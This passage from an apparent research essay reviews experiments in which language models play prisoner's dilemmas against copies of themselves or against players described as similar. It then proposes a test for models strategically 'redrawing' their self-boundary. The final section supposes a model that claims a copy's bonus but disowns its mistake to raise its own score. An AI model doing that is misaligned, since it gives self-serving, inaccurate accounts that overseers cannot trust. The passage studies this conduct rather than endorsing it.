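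In a further study, each model actually played three other instances of itself. Sonnet 4 with the collective instruction contributed up to about 2.5 points more when told this, reversing its earlier behavior. Qwen3 with the selfish instruction also contributed up to 2.5 points more, while Llama 4 with the same instruction contributed less. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant. The models faced copies of themselves whether or not anyone told them, so this study, like the others, measured how they responded to a sentence about the other players, not whether they had a boundary of their own.

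Even reliable cooperation wouldn't show that a model counts the other player as itself. The selfish copies described earlier gave each other two units of pleasure because they expected to choose alike, though neither cared about the other. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, found much the same reasoning in language models. Their prisoner's dilemma had the same structure as the copies' game, with "cooperate" for giving and "defect" for taking. They told each of nine models how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0 to 100%.

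Without any mention of similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. When given a similarity score, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in at most 70% of trials, at a score of 80%, and went back to defecting as the score rose further. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

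Selfish calculation would predict a switch in the middle of the scale. In the copies' game, each player gets 2 if both give and 1 if both take; otherwise the taker gets 3 and the giver 0. Let p be the probability that the second player matches the first player's choice. Giving is then worth 2p to the first player. If the second player otherwise does the opposite, taking is worth p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p, so giving is better when p is above three quarters. If the second player always takes when it isn't matching, taking is worth 1, so giving is better when p is above a half. Kundu and colleagues found models making both assumptions, but more often the second.

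The models' written reasoning supports this reading. They regularly mentioned maximising their own payoff and, as the score rose, argued more often that similar players would choose alike. They rarely mentioned the two players' total payoff, which should matter to a model with a wider self. Kundu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation depended on whether models expected the other player to reason as they did, not on whether the other player was the same model.

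The written reasoning doesn't perfectly explain why a model acts, and some of the results are hard to explain as careful calculation. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 cooperated to some extent even when they learned only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. Scores made of random noise also influenced Gemini and Claude. Such models may be responding to the suggestion that cooperation is appropriate. Whether they are calculating or responding to that suggestion, they are reacting to information in the prompt and still trying to maximise their own payoffs.

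### Testing for redrawing

No model in these experiments gets a better score by changing what it counts as itself, so the experiments cannot detect redrawing. Hao and Ho's trained models would be a good starting point for a test that could, because their boundary is known in advance. A researcher could tell a model that identifies with its weights that an identical deployment has either won a bonus or made a serious mistake, and that its own score will include whatever it claims as its own. Under the boundary it was trained to use, the deployment counts as part of the model in both cases. If the model claimed the bonus but disowned the mistake, the difference would have to come from the stakes.

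Even this would need a check, because people often take credit for a colleague's success and keep quiet about his failures, and a model trained on their writing might imitate them without pursuing any score. The researcher could reverse the scoring, so that claiming the mistake raised the model's score and claiming the bonus lowered it. A model only imitating people would still claim the bonus, but one redrawing its boundary to meet its goal would now claim the mistake.
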